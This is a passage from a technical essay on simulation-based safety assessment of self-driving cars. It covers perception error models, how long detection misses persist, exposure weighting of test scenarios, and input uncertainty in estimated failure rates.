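If the software detects the object, the errors in its distance and direction follow a bell curve. Each combination has seven parameters. Covering distances out to 100 metres would require 480 combinations, and so 3,360 parameters, to be estimated from less than six hours of driving. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates across neighbouring cells and give any cell without data the average of its neighbours. In the simulation, the model first determines whether each object is visible to the planner, then draws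 errors for the visible ones.

### Three sensor set-ups

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for Apollo with a front camera only, with lidar only, and with all sensors. They ran each model 500 times in three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or the car ahead, which they consider as serious as a collision:

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
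|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. It failed because its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates alone would not have revealed this problem. The size of those errors partly depends on the 10-metre matching limit, since some of these detections would have counted as misses under a stricter limit.

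The experiment shows large differences between the set-ups, but it can't show that the lidar car is safe. Zero failures in 500 runs is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability of up to 0.6 per cent. The tests were also all virtual, and Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating an error model fitted to real data would require physical tests, to check that the car behaves the same way with the model as with its real sensors.

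Their model only adds errors to objects that exist and never produces false ones, so it can't reproduce a crash in which a car brakes for nothing and gets hit from behind. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) grade a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake and a persistent false object by how much speed the car would lose. In nuScenes and a similar dataset, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. An error model can therefore match a detector's average error rate and still misrepresent the minority of errors that could cause a crash.

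### The Stanford error model

Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a report from Stanford University, use a neural network instead of a grid. They run a simulator repeatedly and record the difference $x$ between the true positions and speeds and those the car perceives. The network then learns a mixture of bell curves that depends on the true scene $s$:

$$\eta(x\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(s)\,\mathcal N\big(x\mid\mu_k(s),\Sigma_k(s)\big)$$

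The errors can therefore grow smoothly with distance. The formula also gives the probability density of any error, which importance sampling requires.

Moss and colleagues tested the fit by adding noise with a known distribution. In one case, the fitted model scored 0.16 on a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, compared with 21.9 for the baseline. But the baseline was a bell curve with randomly chosen parameters. The true noise was also a bell curve, which the fitted model, a mixture of bell curves, could reproduce exactly. A real detector's errors may not follow a bell curve.

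Moss and colleagues then used the fitted errors to test a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. With random sampling, the car crashed in 0.16 per cent of motorway merges and 18.9 per cent of encounters at a pedestrian crossing. A search for likely failures raised these figures to 10 and 70 per cent. They describe the failure rate from the search as biased. The rates from random sampling are closer to a model failure rate, but they apply only to scenarios chosen because they often lead to collisions.

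The network's only input is the current scene. If a stopped car stays in view for a second, the model draws a new error at every step, even if the real software would make the same mistake the whole time.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose that a detector misses an object in 5 per cent of frames, and that the car crashes if the detector misses it in ten particular consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability is

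$$0.05^{10}\approx1\times10^{-13}$$

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. To keep the overall miss rate at 5 per cent, a detection must be followed by a miss with probability 0.0053. The crash probability becomes

$$0.05\times0.9^9\approx0.019$$

which is about 200 billion times as high. The table shows how it depends on the chance that a miss continues:

| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Probability of ten misses in a row |
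|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | $1\times10^{-13}$ |
| 0.5 | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.032 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies the result by less than five, so a rough estimate of persistence is far better than assuming independence.

The persistence of misses also determines how much the rest of the software can reduce the risk of a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car, so the tracker raises the number of consecutive misses needed for a crash from 5 to 14. If the detector misses the car 5 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, this makes the crash 500 billion times less likely. If each miss continues with probability 0.9, the tracker reduces the crash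 probability only from 0.033 to 0.013.

In simulations for *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), injected perception errors were more dangerous the longer they lasted. Of the types tested, missed objects and blind regions were most strongly associated with safety problems.

Leaving out a lasting condition such as weather has a similar effect to ignoring persistence. If the detector misses 3 per cent of frames in dry weather and 23 per cent in rain, and it rains 10 per cent of the time, the average miss rate is still 5 per cent. Even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of ten in a row is $4\times10^{-8}$, about 400,000 times the estimate based on the average miss rate. Piazzoni and colleagues list weather as a condition to add to their model.

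### Data that reveal persistence

Separately labelled images can show that a detector misses 5 per cent of objects, but measuring how long the misses last requires labelled sequences that follow each object from frame to frame.

The labels also have to be frequent enough to show how likely a miss is to continue from one frame to the next. Labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is five frames for a detector that runs ten times a second. If the true chance that a miss continues is 0.9 per frame, a miss at one label is followed by a miss at the next with probability 0.59. An analyst who used 0.59 as the chance per frame would underestimate the probability of ten consecutive misses by a factor of about 40.

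A model that matches both the detector's overall miss rate and the chance that one miss follows another may still underestimate the probability of long runs of misses. Suppose that the detector never sees 1 per cent of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses each of the others independently in 4.04 per cent of frames. The overall miss rate is 5 per cent, and a miss is followed by another with probability 0.23. A Markov chain fitted to these two values gives a probability of $1\times10^{-7}$ for ten misses in a row. The true value is 0.01, because the detector misses the same 1 per cent of pedestrians in every frame. Comparing the lengths of runs of misses in the model and in the detector's data, object by object, would reveal the error.

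*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models these durations directly. In its example, an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for an average of 0.8 seconds at high speed between junctions, and 2.9 seconds at low speed within a junction, before the car either detects it late or crashes. The paper describes each duration by a single rate. If that means an exponential distribution, only 0.2 per cent of the high-speed lapses would last more than 5 seconds. As with the Markov chain, that figure would be far too low if there are some objects the software never detects.

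*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports that many perception error models carry information from one step to the next. To reweight such runs with the likelihood ratio of Delecki and colleagues, the tester must include the previous error in the simulation's state. Otherwise the weights treat the errors as independent and give ten misses in a row a probability of one in ten trillion.

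Innes and Ramamoorthy model perception errors with a Gaussian process, which makes errors similar when features such as distance and occlusion are similar. This produces lasting errors if the simulator draws all the errors in a run jointly. They estimate failure probabilities by repeatedly copying the runs that came closest to failure and continuing each copy with new random errors. Each copy should keep any error already under way, or the detector will suddenly start working again when the copy begins.

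### Errors that several sensors share

A car with both a camera and lidar may still detect an object when one of them misses it. Suppose that each sensor misses an object in 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it in 1 in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses happen in spray that blinds both, they both miss it in about 1 in 10,000 encounters, roughly a hundred times as often.

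Piazzoni and colleagues fit one model to the combined output of all the sensors, so they do not need to multiply separate probabilities. The model therefore reflects any recorded cases in which several sensors missed the same object, although six hours of driving will contain few of the rarest cases. Testers who model each sensor separately need simultaneous recordings from all of them, including in conditions that could affect several sensors at once.

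The software that combines the sensors can also lose information. For objects straight ahead, Apollo's detection rate fell more slowly with distance when it used only the camera than when it used all its sensors, because the combined system made only partial use of distant camera detections. A simulation that assumes the car detects everything that at least one sensor detects would therefore be too optimistic.

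### Errors in the labels

The labels used as ground truth also contain errors, and these matter more as perception improves. If the software misses 1 object in 1,000, and 5 in 1,000 labels mark an object that isn't there, the apparent miss rate is about 6 in 1,000, six times the true rate. Conversely, if the labels leave out a real pedestrian whom the software detects, the comparison counts that detection as false.

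An object that is missing from both the labels and the software's output isn't counted as an error. This is likely if the labels come from the same lidar data that the software uses, since a dark, distant object may produce too few laser returns for either the labeler or the software to detect it. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a study by Krajewski and others, who used drones as an independent reference for a lidar-based system. A drone can see a car hidden behind a lorry because it views the road from above. Errors that occur in fog or heavy rain would still be hard to measure this way if the drone can't fly in those conditions.

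### A new version of the software

A perception error model describes one version of the software with one set of sensors. An update can lower the average miss rate, which developers often use to judge it, without reducing the number of long lapses. For example, if an update reduces the miss rate from 5 to 3 per cent but raises the chance that one miss follows another from 0.9 to 0.95, the probability of ten misses in a row stays at about 0.019.

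Developers can replay old sensor recordings through the new software and refit the error model without new driving. The recordings should not come from the software's training data, because a detector usually makes fewer errors on examples it has learned from. If the old simulation runs contain enough failures, reweighting them with the new error probabilities may make new simulations unnecessary. A change of camera or lidar is harder to handle, since old recordings don't show what the new sensor would have measured.

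### Rendering the sensor data

A simulator that renders camera images and lidar readings can run the actual perception software, so the tester no longer has to choose a formula for the software's errors or estimate how long they persist. The software can also produce false objects without the tester adding them. After an update, the tester runs the new version. Spray can affect the camera and the lidar together if the simulator models its effect on both.

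The tester still has to assume how often spray, low sun or dark clothing occurs. Rendering also adds a source of error, because the software may respond differently to artificial data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reports that simulators often leave out delays, drift in motion sensors and GPS errors caused by reflected signals. Drift and reflections can affect many readings in a row, so leaving them out may remove the kind of persistent error that matters most. Developers from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception particularly difficult to test in simulation. They said a simulator can be good enough to test a planner but unsuitable for testing perception.

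Chen, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *SaLF*, tested a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and renders them again for camera and lidar. They ran the same driving software on real and rendered data from 187 motorway sequences and compared the detected objects. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.74 for UniSim, an earlier renderer. The simulator's developers ran the test themselves, and most of them work at the self-driving company Waabi.

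This figure doesn't show whether the software makes the same mistakes on both kinds of data. The detections might agree for nearby cars and differ for distant pedestrians, or the misses might be equally common but last longer on rendered images. The comparison also followed the recorded drives, but an agent under test may leave that path and see the scene from a new position. When the team moved the virtual camera by 2 metres, they measured how realistic the images looked overall but not whether the detections still matched.

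Other recent measurements are less direct:

- *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the images themselves. Purely simulated camera images had a similarity of 0.21 to real ones, where identical images score 1. Mixing real and simulated input raised this to 0.93 and reduced the lidar error by more than 60 per cent. A detector may tolerate large visible differences and still fail because of a small one, so these scores can't be converted into error rates.
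- *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that object detection gets worse between real and simulated data, mainly because the sensor data differ. It notes similar losses between real datasets recorded with different sensors, so simulation is not the only cause.
- *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) compared whole drives in 50 short clips. Running the perception software on rendered data changed the car's path only slightly compared with feeding in real perception results. Fifty clips of following and cut-ins are too few to show whether rare errors match.

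A perception model may give the same output for a real image and an artificial one for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for small changes to an image that would shift a model's output by a set amount, then compared where these changes fell in matching real and artificial images. They tested one model that predicts the steering angle and two that mark the road surface and lane lines. Across ten image generators, close agreement in output was at best a weak sign that the model relied on the same parts of both images. For example, a steering model might give the same answer for both while following lane markings in the real image and something in the background of the artificial one. It could then behave differently in each once the markings fade. The study did not test object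 detectors.

Rendering also takes more computing time. A ten-second run with one camera at ten images per second needs 100 images. UniSim would take about 77 seconds to render them on one graphics card, and the faster renderer of Chen, Haines and their team would take about 2 seconds. Even at the faster speed, rendering the 350 million runs that plain simulation needs for the bell-curve agent would take about 20 years.

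Importance sampling can reduce that number, but it is harder to apply to rendered data. The tester can make a long run of misses more likely in an error model and knows exactly how to reweight it, but can change rendered data only by changing the scene, for instance by adding rain or darker clothing, and must find out which changes make the software fail. An error model can help narrow this search because the tester can use it to find which misses would lead to a crash. The tester can then render those situations to check whether the real software misses the object and for how long.

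## Weighting test scenarios by how often they occur

To convert a failure probability per cut-in into a failure rate per mile, an analyst needs to know how often the agent encounters cut-ins, which safety engineers call its *exposure*. An analyst who adds up the rates for several kinds of situation also has to account for any that nobody thought to simulate.

### From a description to a single test

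Engineers describe test situations at several levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A *logical scenario* turns the description into parameters and gives each one a range or a probability distribution. A *concrete scenario* fixes every parameter, such as a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, so that a simulator can run it. ISO 34501 adds an "abstract" level after the functional one. A logical scenario with a probability distribution is a nominal model for one kind of event, and a concrete scenario is a single draw from it.

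Some testers use only the ranges of the scenario parameters. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed rear-end crashes in China and described them by the speeds of the two cars, the distance between the cars and the acceleration of the car ahead. Zhou divided the ranges into steps, which gave 60,480 concrete scenarios, and compared search methods by the share of the dangerous scenarios each method found. That share can't give a failure rate, because the grid contains no information about how often each scenario occurs.

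The parameter ranges can also exclude dangerous scenarios. Zhou removed values beyond the upper and lower quartiles as outliers. Taken literally, this keeps only the middle half of each parameter's values, so if the four parameters were independent, only about 6 per cent of the crashes would lie inside all the ranges. Within these ranges, the car ahead has an average deceleration of at most 1.85 m/s², which is gentle braking.

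### The exposure sum

Let $e_k$ be the expected number of encounters with scenario class $k$ per mile, and $\mu_k$ the probability that the agent fails in one of them. The failure rate per mile is

$$\Lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\,\mu_k+\Lambda_0$$

where $\Lambda_0$ is the rate of failures in situations that belong to no class. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar calculation that also weights each crash by its consequences, such as injuries.

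Suppose that cut-ins happen 0.05 times per mile and that the agent crashes in one in a million of them. Suppose also that a fleet has met three wrong-way drivers in 3 million miles, and that the agent crashes in 2 per cent of simulated encounters with one:

| Class | Encounters per mile | Failure probability | Failures per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
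| Wrong-way drivers | $10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | $2\times10^{-8}$ |

Wrong-way drivers are 50,000 times rarer than cut-ins but account for more than a quarter of the total failure rate. Their share is also much less certain, because they were seen only three times. At 95 per cent confidence, three sightings are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so wrong-way drivers contribute between $0.4\times10^{-8}$ and $5.8\times10^{-8}$ failures per mile. More simulations would not narrow that range, because it comes from the small number of sightings.

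A class of scenario that the fleet never encountered in those 3 million miles could occur up to $10^{-6}$ times per mile, again at 95 per cent confidence. If the agent always failed in that class, it could add up to $10^{-6}$ failures per mile, 14 times as many as cut-ins and wrong-way drivers together. Lowering the bound to their combined failure rate of $7\times10^{-8}$ per mile would take 43 million miles without an occurrence.

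### Counting encounters

*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) measures exposure per hour. Software tags activities in driving data, such as braking or changing lanes, and searches for combinations of tags that match each scenario class. If encounters occur independently at a constant rate, as the range for wrong-way drivers also assumes, the number per hour follows a Poisson distribution.

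Real encounters can come in clusters. If all three wrong-way drivers appeared in the same hour because of confusing roadworks, they would reveal less about the long-run rate than three separate incidents. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, therefore estimate the variance of the exposure from the variation between hours:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(m_i-\frac Nn\Big)^2$$

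Here $m_i$ is the number of encounters in hour $i$, and $N$ is the total over $n$ hours. With many hours of data, three sightings in one hour give a standard error about 1.7 times as large as three sightings in different hours.

The classes also must not overlap, or the sum counts some failures twice. For example, a car ahead can brake while another overtakes, and the method of de Gelder and colleagues allows such a scenario to belong to several classes. An analyst can avoid double counting by assigning each failure to only one class.

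The exposure and the failure probability have to use the same definition of the scenario class. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) found more than 2.1 million turns at junctions in the 34.5 million miles of the SHRP2 driving study, or one every 16 miles. Crashes involving turns at junctions occurred 9.14 times per million miles, or about one per 7,000 turns. But the crash count includes cases in which another vehicle was turning, while the turn count covers only the instrumented car, so the crash rate for the car's own turns must be lower. Counting only police-reported crashes would also make the rate about ten times smaller.

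Dividing scenarios into finer classes leaves fewer observations of each. Popov and colleagues divide driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is travelling above 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking. Their recordings contain only two cases of a car starting to brake while it stayed at a junction and above that speed. The upper end of the 95 per cent range for how often this happens is about 30 times the lower end.

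Whether a car passes a test can depend on how finely the analyst divides the classes. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate of harmful events for each functional scenario. With a limit of $3\times10^{-8}$ per mile, the car in the example fails on cut-ins, which contribute $5\times10^{-8}$. If the tester treats cut-ins from the left and from the right as separate scenarios, and the two are equally common and handled equally well, each contributes $2.5\times10^{-8}$ and the same car passes. Limiting the sum of the rates across scenarios avoids this problem.

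### Distributions within a class

The failure probability $\mu_k$ depends on the distribution of the parameters within the class. Instead of choosing a formula such as an exponential curve, an analyst can use *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded event:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{Nh^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K\Big(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\Big)$$

$K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The number of parameters is $d$. To draw a new event, the program picks a recorded one at random and adds noise of size $h$ to each parameter.

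De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, applied this method to 2,916 cut-ins from highD, the German motorway recordings. They described each cut-in by the speed of the following car, the forward and sideways speeds of the car cutting in, and the distance between the two cars. They also fitted a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that reshapes a bell curve through a series of reversible steps. The agent under test was a driver model that brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows.

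The estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the normalizing flow. The recordings are of little help in choosing between them. The flow scored better overall on cut-ins held back from the fit, but the two methods scored about the same on the most extreme ones once each was fitted to more than 40 per cent of the data. De Gelder and his co-authors say that they can't argue that either estimate is better without knowing the true value.

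Kernel density estimation can overestimate or underestimate a failure rate, depending on how far the failures lie from the data. The method adds noise to the recorded values, which widens the distribution. Suppose that the agent fails when one of four standard normal parameters exceeds a threshold. For 2,916 recordings, a common rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of about 0.35, which makes the fitted curve 6 per cent too wide. With a threshold of 3, which a few recordings exceed, the estimate is about 1.7 times the true rate. With a threshold of 5, it is typically about a hundredth of the true rate, because the largest recorded value is usually near 3.5 and the fitted tail beyond it comes only from the added noise.

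In the highD test, the kernel estimates fell as the number of recordings grew. Adding data reduces the bandwidth, so the drop suggests that many of the simulated collisions were close enough to the recorded cut-ins for the kernel's widening of the distribution to raise the estimate.

### Combinations of rare values

With more parameters, the recordings spread more thinly and the bandwidth has to grow. A *copula* reduces the problem by separating the distribution of each parameter from the way the parameters vary together. If $f_j$ is the density of parameter $j$ and $u_j$ is the share of events with a smaller value of that parameter, then

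$$\hat p(x_1,\dots,x_d)=f_1(x_1)\cdots f_d(x_d)\;c(u_1,\dots,u_d)$$

The copula density $c$ equals 1 everywhere if the parameters are independent.

Collisions often need several unfavourable values at once, such as a short gap and hard braking, and $c$ determines how common that corner of the distribution is. Suppose that each of two values occurs in one event in 1,000. The table shows how often they occur together under three assumptions:

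| Assumption | Both in the same event | Multiple of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | about 50 |
| Student's t copula, correlation 0.5, 3 degrees of freedom | $3\times10^{-4}$ | about 300 |

The Gaussian copula uses the dependence pattern of a multivariate bell curve. If one variable takes an extreme value, the chance that another does too falls toward zero as the values considered become more extreme. Under the t copula, that chance levels off above zero, as one would expect if a distracted driver caused both extremes. Measuring the correlation therefore isn't enough to determine how often extreme values coincide.

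Drawing scenario parameters independently can also make the estimated failure rate too high, for example by pairing high speeds with short gaps that drivers leave only in slow traffic.

*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) fits copulas using an unusually large dataset of about 18 million events in which a vehicle braked ahead of a Mercedes-Benz customer's car. In one of its two scenarios, a single Gaussian copula had an average log-likelihood of $-12.0$, far worse than the $-9.4$ of a mixture of ten bell curves. A copula built from a mixture of four bell curves reached $-9.6$. In the other scenario, the three models were much closer, and the mixture copula did best. As with the cut-in models, these scores don't show which model is accurate in the corner.

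A *Bayesian network* builds the joint distribution from cause and effect. The analyst draws arrows between parameters that influence each other and fits each one given its direct causes:

$$\hat p(x)=\prod_{j}p\big(x_j\mid \text{causes of }x_j\big)$$

For instance, weather might affect speed, and speed might affect the gap. Each factor involves only a few parameters, so it needs less data, but every missing arrow is an independence assumption. In *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation*, Sharp (2020) used such a network to model a car leaving its lane and revealing another vehicle ahead. Where driving data were missing, Sharp based the distributions on expert assumptions. The failing runs showed which parameters affected the failure probability most, and so which distributions to improve first.

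### Situations in no class

$\Lambda_0$ is the hardest term to estimate. One way to look for missing classes is to check how much of a recording the existing classes cover. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, searched the highD dataset for ten classes and found more than 200,000 scenarios. The counts ranged from 102,308 for following a car at steady speed to 819 for merging between two cars. At least one class applied in about 75 per cent of the recorded moments.

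The quarter of the recording that no scenario class covered was mostly harmless. Adding the class "no vehicle ahead" would raise the coverage to 100 per cent. The researchers point out that a class as broad as "driving on a motorway" would have nearly the same effect while describing almost nothing. Coverage of a recording also gives no information about events that never occurred in it.

They therefore distinguish coverage from *completeness*, which depends on whether details are missing from the data or from the description of the scenarios. If the recording lacks the path of a nearby motorcycle, coverage can be high even though the simulation omits the vehicle that matters. They leave measuring completeness to future work.

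A rule from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the rarest classes to judge how much is still missing. If the classes occur independently at constant rates, the combined rate of all classes not yet seen is approximately

$$\frac{\text{number of classes seen exactly once}}{\text{miles driven}}$$

If five kinds of event each appeared once in 3 million miles, new kinds should appear about $1.7\times10^{-6}$ times per mile. If the agent failed in even 5 per cent of them, they would add more failures than the cut-ins in the example. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events, and it does not show how the agent will respond to new ones. Field records of crashes and driver takeovers can help predict the agent's response.

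### What the standards require

Car makers have long rated exposure by judgement. Under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning components, experts score the exposure to a hazardous situation from 0 ("incredible") to 4 ("high probability"). They add this to their scores for the severity of the harm and the difficulty of avoiding it, and a total of 10 brings the strictest requirements. De Gelder and colleagues (2021) object that different engineers can reach different scores and that five levels of risk are too coarse.

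ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as a camera that fails to recognise an obstacle. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, it requires developers to evaluate the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, which involves estimating how likely those scenarios are. The draft of the standard that de Gelder and colleagues examined in 2021 expressed exposure as a probability but gave no method for estimating it. ISO 34502 (2022) sets out a general framework for evaluating safety with scenarios.

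United Nations rules refer to exposure less directly. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For critical situations such as sudden braking ahead, it uses a model of an attentive human driver to decide which collisions the system must prevent. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) interprets "foreseeable" as a range of parameter values that real events have less than a chosen probability of falling outside. Earlier work assumed the parameters were independent when setting this range, whereas this paper uses kernel density estimation or extreme value theory.

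A limit of this kind helps decide what to require of a car, but the excluded events still happen. If a tester in the earlier example ignores the most extreme 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, the agent will still meet one of these $5\times10^{-6}$ times per mile, which is 100 times the estimated crash rate from all cut-ins.

The United Nations has also developed a broader framework for approving automated vehicles, which combines simulation, track tests and road tests. It requires the test scenarios to cover the *operational design domain*, the conditions the developer designed the system for. In 2024, de Gelder and colleagues still left the question of how much coverage is enough to future work. They add that a car must be safe in the conditions it meets on the road, which may differ from those in its design domain.

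### Logs that differ from the service

The calculated exposure describes the driving in the log. If the planned service differs from the log in a known way, the analyst can reweight the data. Suppose the agent fails $5\times10^{-8}$ times per mile in dry weather and $4\times10^{-7}$ times per mile in rain. A test fleet that drove 10 per cent of its miles in rain would average $8.5\times10^{-8}$ failures per mile, while a service with 25 per cent in rain would average $1.4\times10^{-7}$. Ali and colleagues make a similar correction for drivers, reweighting the SHRP2 results because the study's volunteers did not match the national population.

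Reweighting can't make up for conditions that are missing from the data. A fleet that drives only from April to October may have no data on snow, and a fleet that keeps to approved routes may never encounter a tram. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as whether people who agree to be filmed drive more carefully.

A log can also be selective because of what triggers a recording. The Mercedes-Benz cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation and the customer had consented. If $t(x)$ is the probability that event $x$ triggers a report, the reported events follow

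$$p(x\mid\text{report})=\frac{p(x)\,t(x)}{\int p(x')\,t(x')\,dx'}$$

Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that only critical scenarios matter for validation and that their overall frequency could correct for the selection. This works if the systems detect all critical situations equally well. But when a system fails to detect the car ahead, $t(x)$ may be close to zero, and these events matter most for testing perception.

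Some exposures depend on the agent. Drivers cut in more often when a test car leaves a long gap, but most of these cut-ins are mild. If an update makes the car follow more closely, fewer drivers may cut in, but those who do will leave less room. Both $e_k$ and the parameter distribution then change, so exposures from the old log no longer apply. The same problem arises when developers use data from human drivers, who choose different speeds and gaps.

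In a new city, a short period of local driving is enough to check how often common events occur, but not rare ones. In 10,000 miles, a fleet would encounter about 500 cut-ins at the old rate, enough to estimate the local rate to within about 9 per cent. But if it met no wrong-way drivers, their rate could still be as high as $3\times10^{-4}$ per mile, 300 times the rate observed elsewhere. The developer has to assume that wrong-way driving is about as common as in the old city, or look for other evidence, such as police reports and road layouts.

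## Carrying uncertainty about the model into the failure rate

Three sightings of wrong-way drivers left a wide range of plausible values for their true frequency. A nominal model fitted to limited recordings likewise leaves a range of plausible failure rates, which an analyst can calculate.

### Chance and ignorance

Whether the next driver cuts in sharply is a matter of chance, and the analyst knows only roughly how often drivers on the road do so. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatory* and the second *epistemic*. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise.

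The division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the model. A review of earthquake forecasting from the National Academies Press compares a model in which earthquakes strike at random across a region with one in which the region contains faults at unknown locations. The model with faults has much more epistemic uncertainty, but the average hazard is about the same in both. In traffic, a model with one distribution for all drivers represents recklessness as chance, while a model with two types of driver has an unknown share of reckless drivers that must be estimated.

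### Two sources of variance

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $m$ recordings, and let $\hat\mu_N$ be the failure probability estimated from $N$ runs. Its deviation from its own average has two parts:

$$\hat\mu_N-\mathbb E[\hat\mu_N]=\big(\hat\mu_N-\mu(\hat\theta)\big)+\big(\mu(\hat\theta)-\mathbb E[\mu(\hat\theta)]\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over all possible datasets and runs. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because the simulation error averages to zero for every value of $\hat\theta$. This leaves

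$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_N)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(\hat\theta)\big)}_{\text{input uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma^2(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{simulation uncertainty}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single weighted run. More runs shrink only the simulation uncertainty, since $N$ does not appear in the other term.

Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, give an approximation for the input uncertainty:

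$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(\hat\theta)\big)\approx\nabla\mu^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,\nabla\mu$$

It combines how poorly the data determine each parameter with how strongly the failure probability depends on it. For the bell-curve agent that fails above 5, the average scores over the failures are 5.19 for the mean and 25.9 for the width. The fitted mean has variance $1/m$, and the fitted width has a relative variance of about $1/(2m)$, so

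$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu(\hat\theta))}{\mu^2}\approx\frac{5.19^2+25.9^2/2}{m}\approx\frac{360}{m}$$

The typical error is about 190 per cent with 100 recordings, 60 per cent with 1,000 and 19 per cent with 10,000. The width accounts for 93 per cent of the variance of this error. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 36,000 recordings, whereas reducing the simulation error to 10 per cent takes 570 well-chosen runs.

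Song and her co-authors also warn of bias, which few papers on input uncertainty mention. Over many datasets of 100 recordings, the failure probability computed from the fitted curve averages about three times the true value, because datasets that happen to have a wide spread give far higher estimates. Yet slightly more than half of the datasets give an estimate that is too low.

### The bootstrap with reweighting

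Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, estimate the input uncertainty without any new simulations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ to the $m$ recordings. Simulate $N$ runs from a proposal $q$, and store each run's disturbances and outcome.
2. Draw $m$ recordings from the original ones with replacement, and refit the model to get new parameters $\theta^{b}$.
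3. Reweight the stored runs as if the disturbances followed the refitted model $p(x;\theta^{b})$, which gives a new failure probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results is the 95 per cent interval.

An ordinary bootstrap would run new simulations for every refitted model, for a total of 10 million runs at 10,000 per model. With very few recordings, it helps to draw the new datasets in step 2 from the fitted distribution instead of the recordings. In a test with ten values from an exponential distribution, 95 per cent intervals made this way contained the true mean 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for plain resampling. With 100 values, both methods were close to 95 per cent.

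The main test used the bell-curve problem with its threshold of 5. The researchers generated a dataset, fitted the mean and width, made 10,000 importance-sampling runs and computed two intervals, one of which ignored input uncertainty. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often each interval contained the true value:

| Data points | Interval for simulation error only | Bootstrap with reweighting | Average width of bootstrap interval |
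|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | $8.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ |

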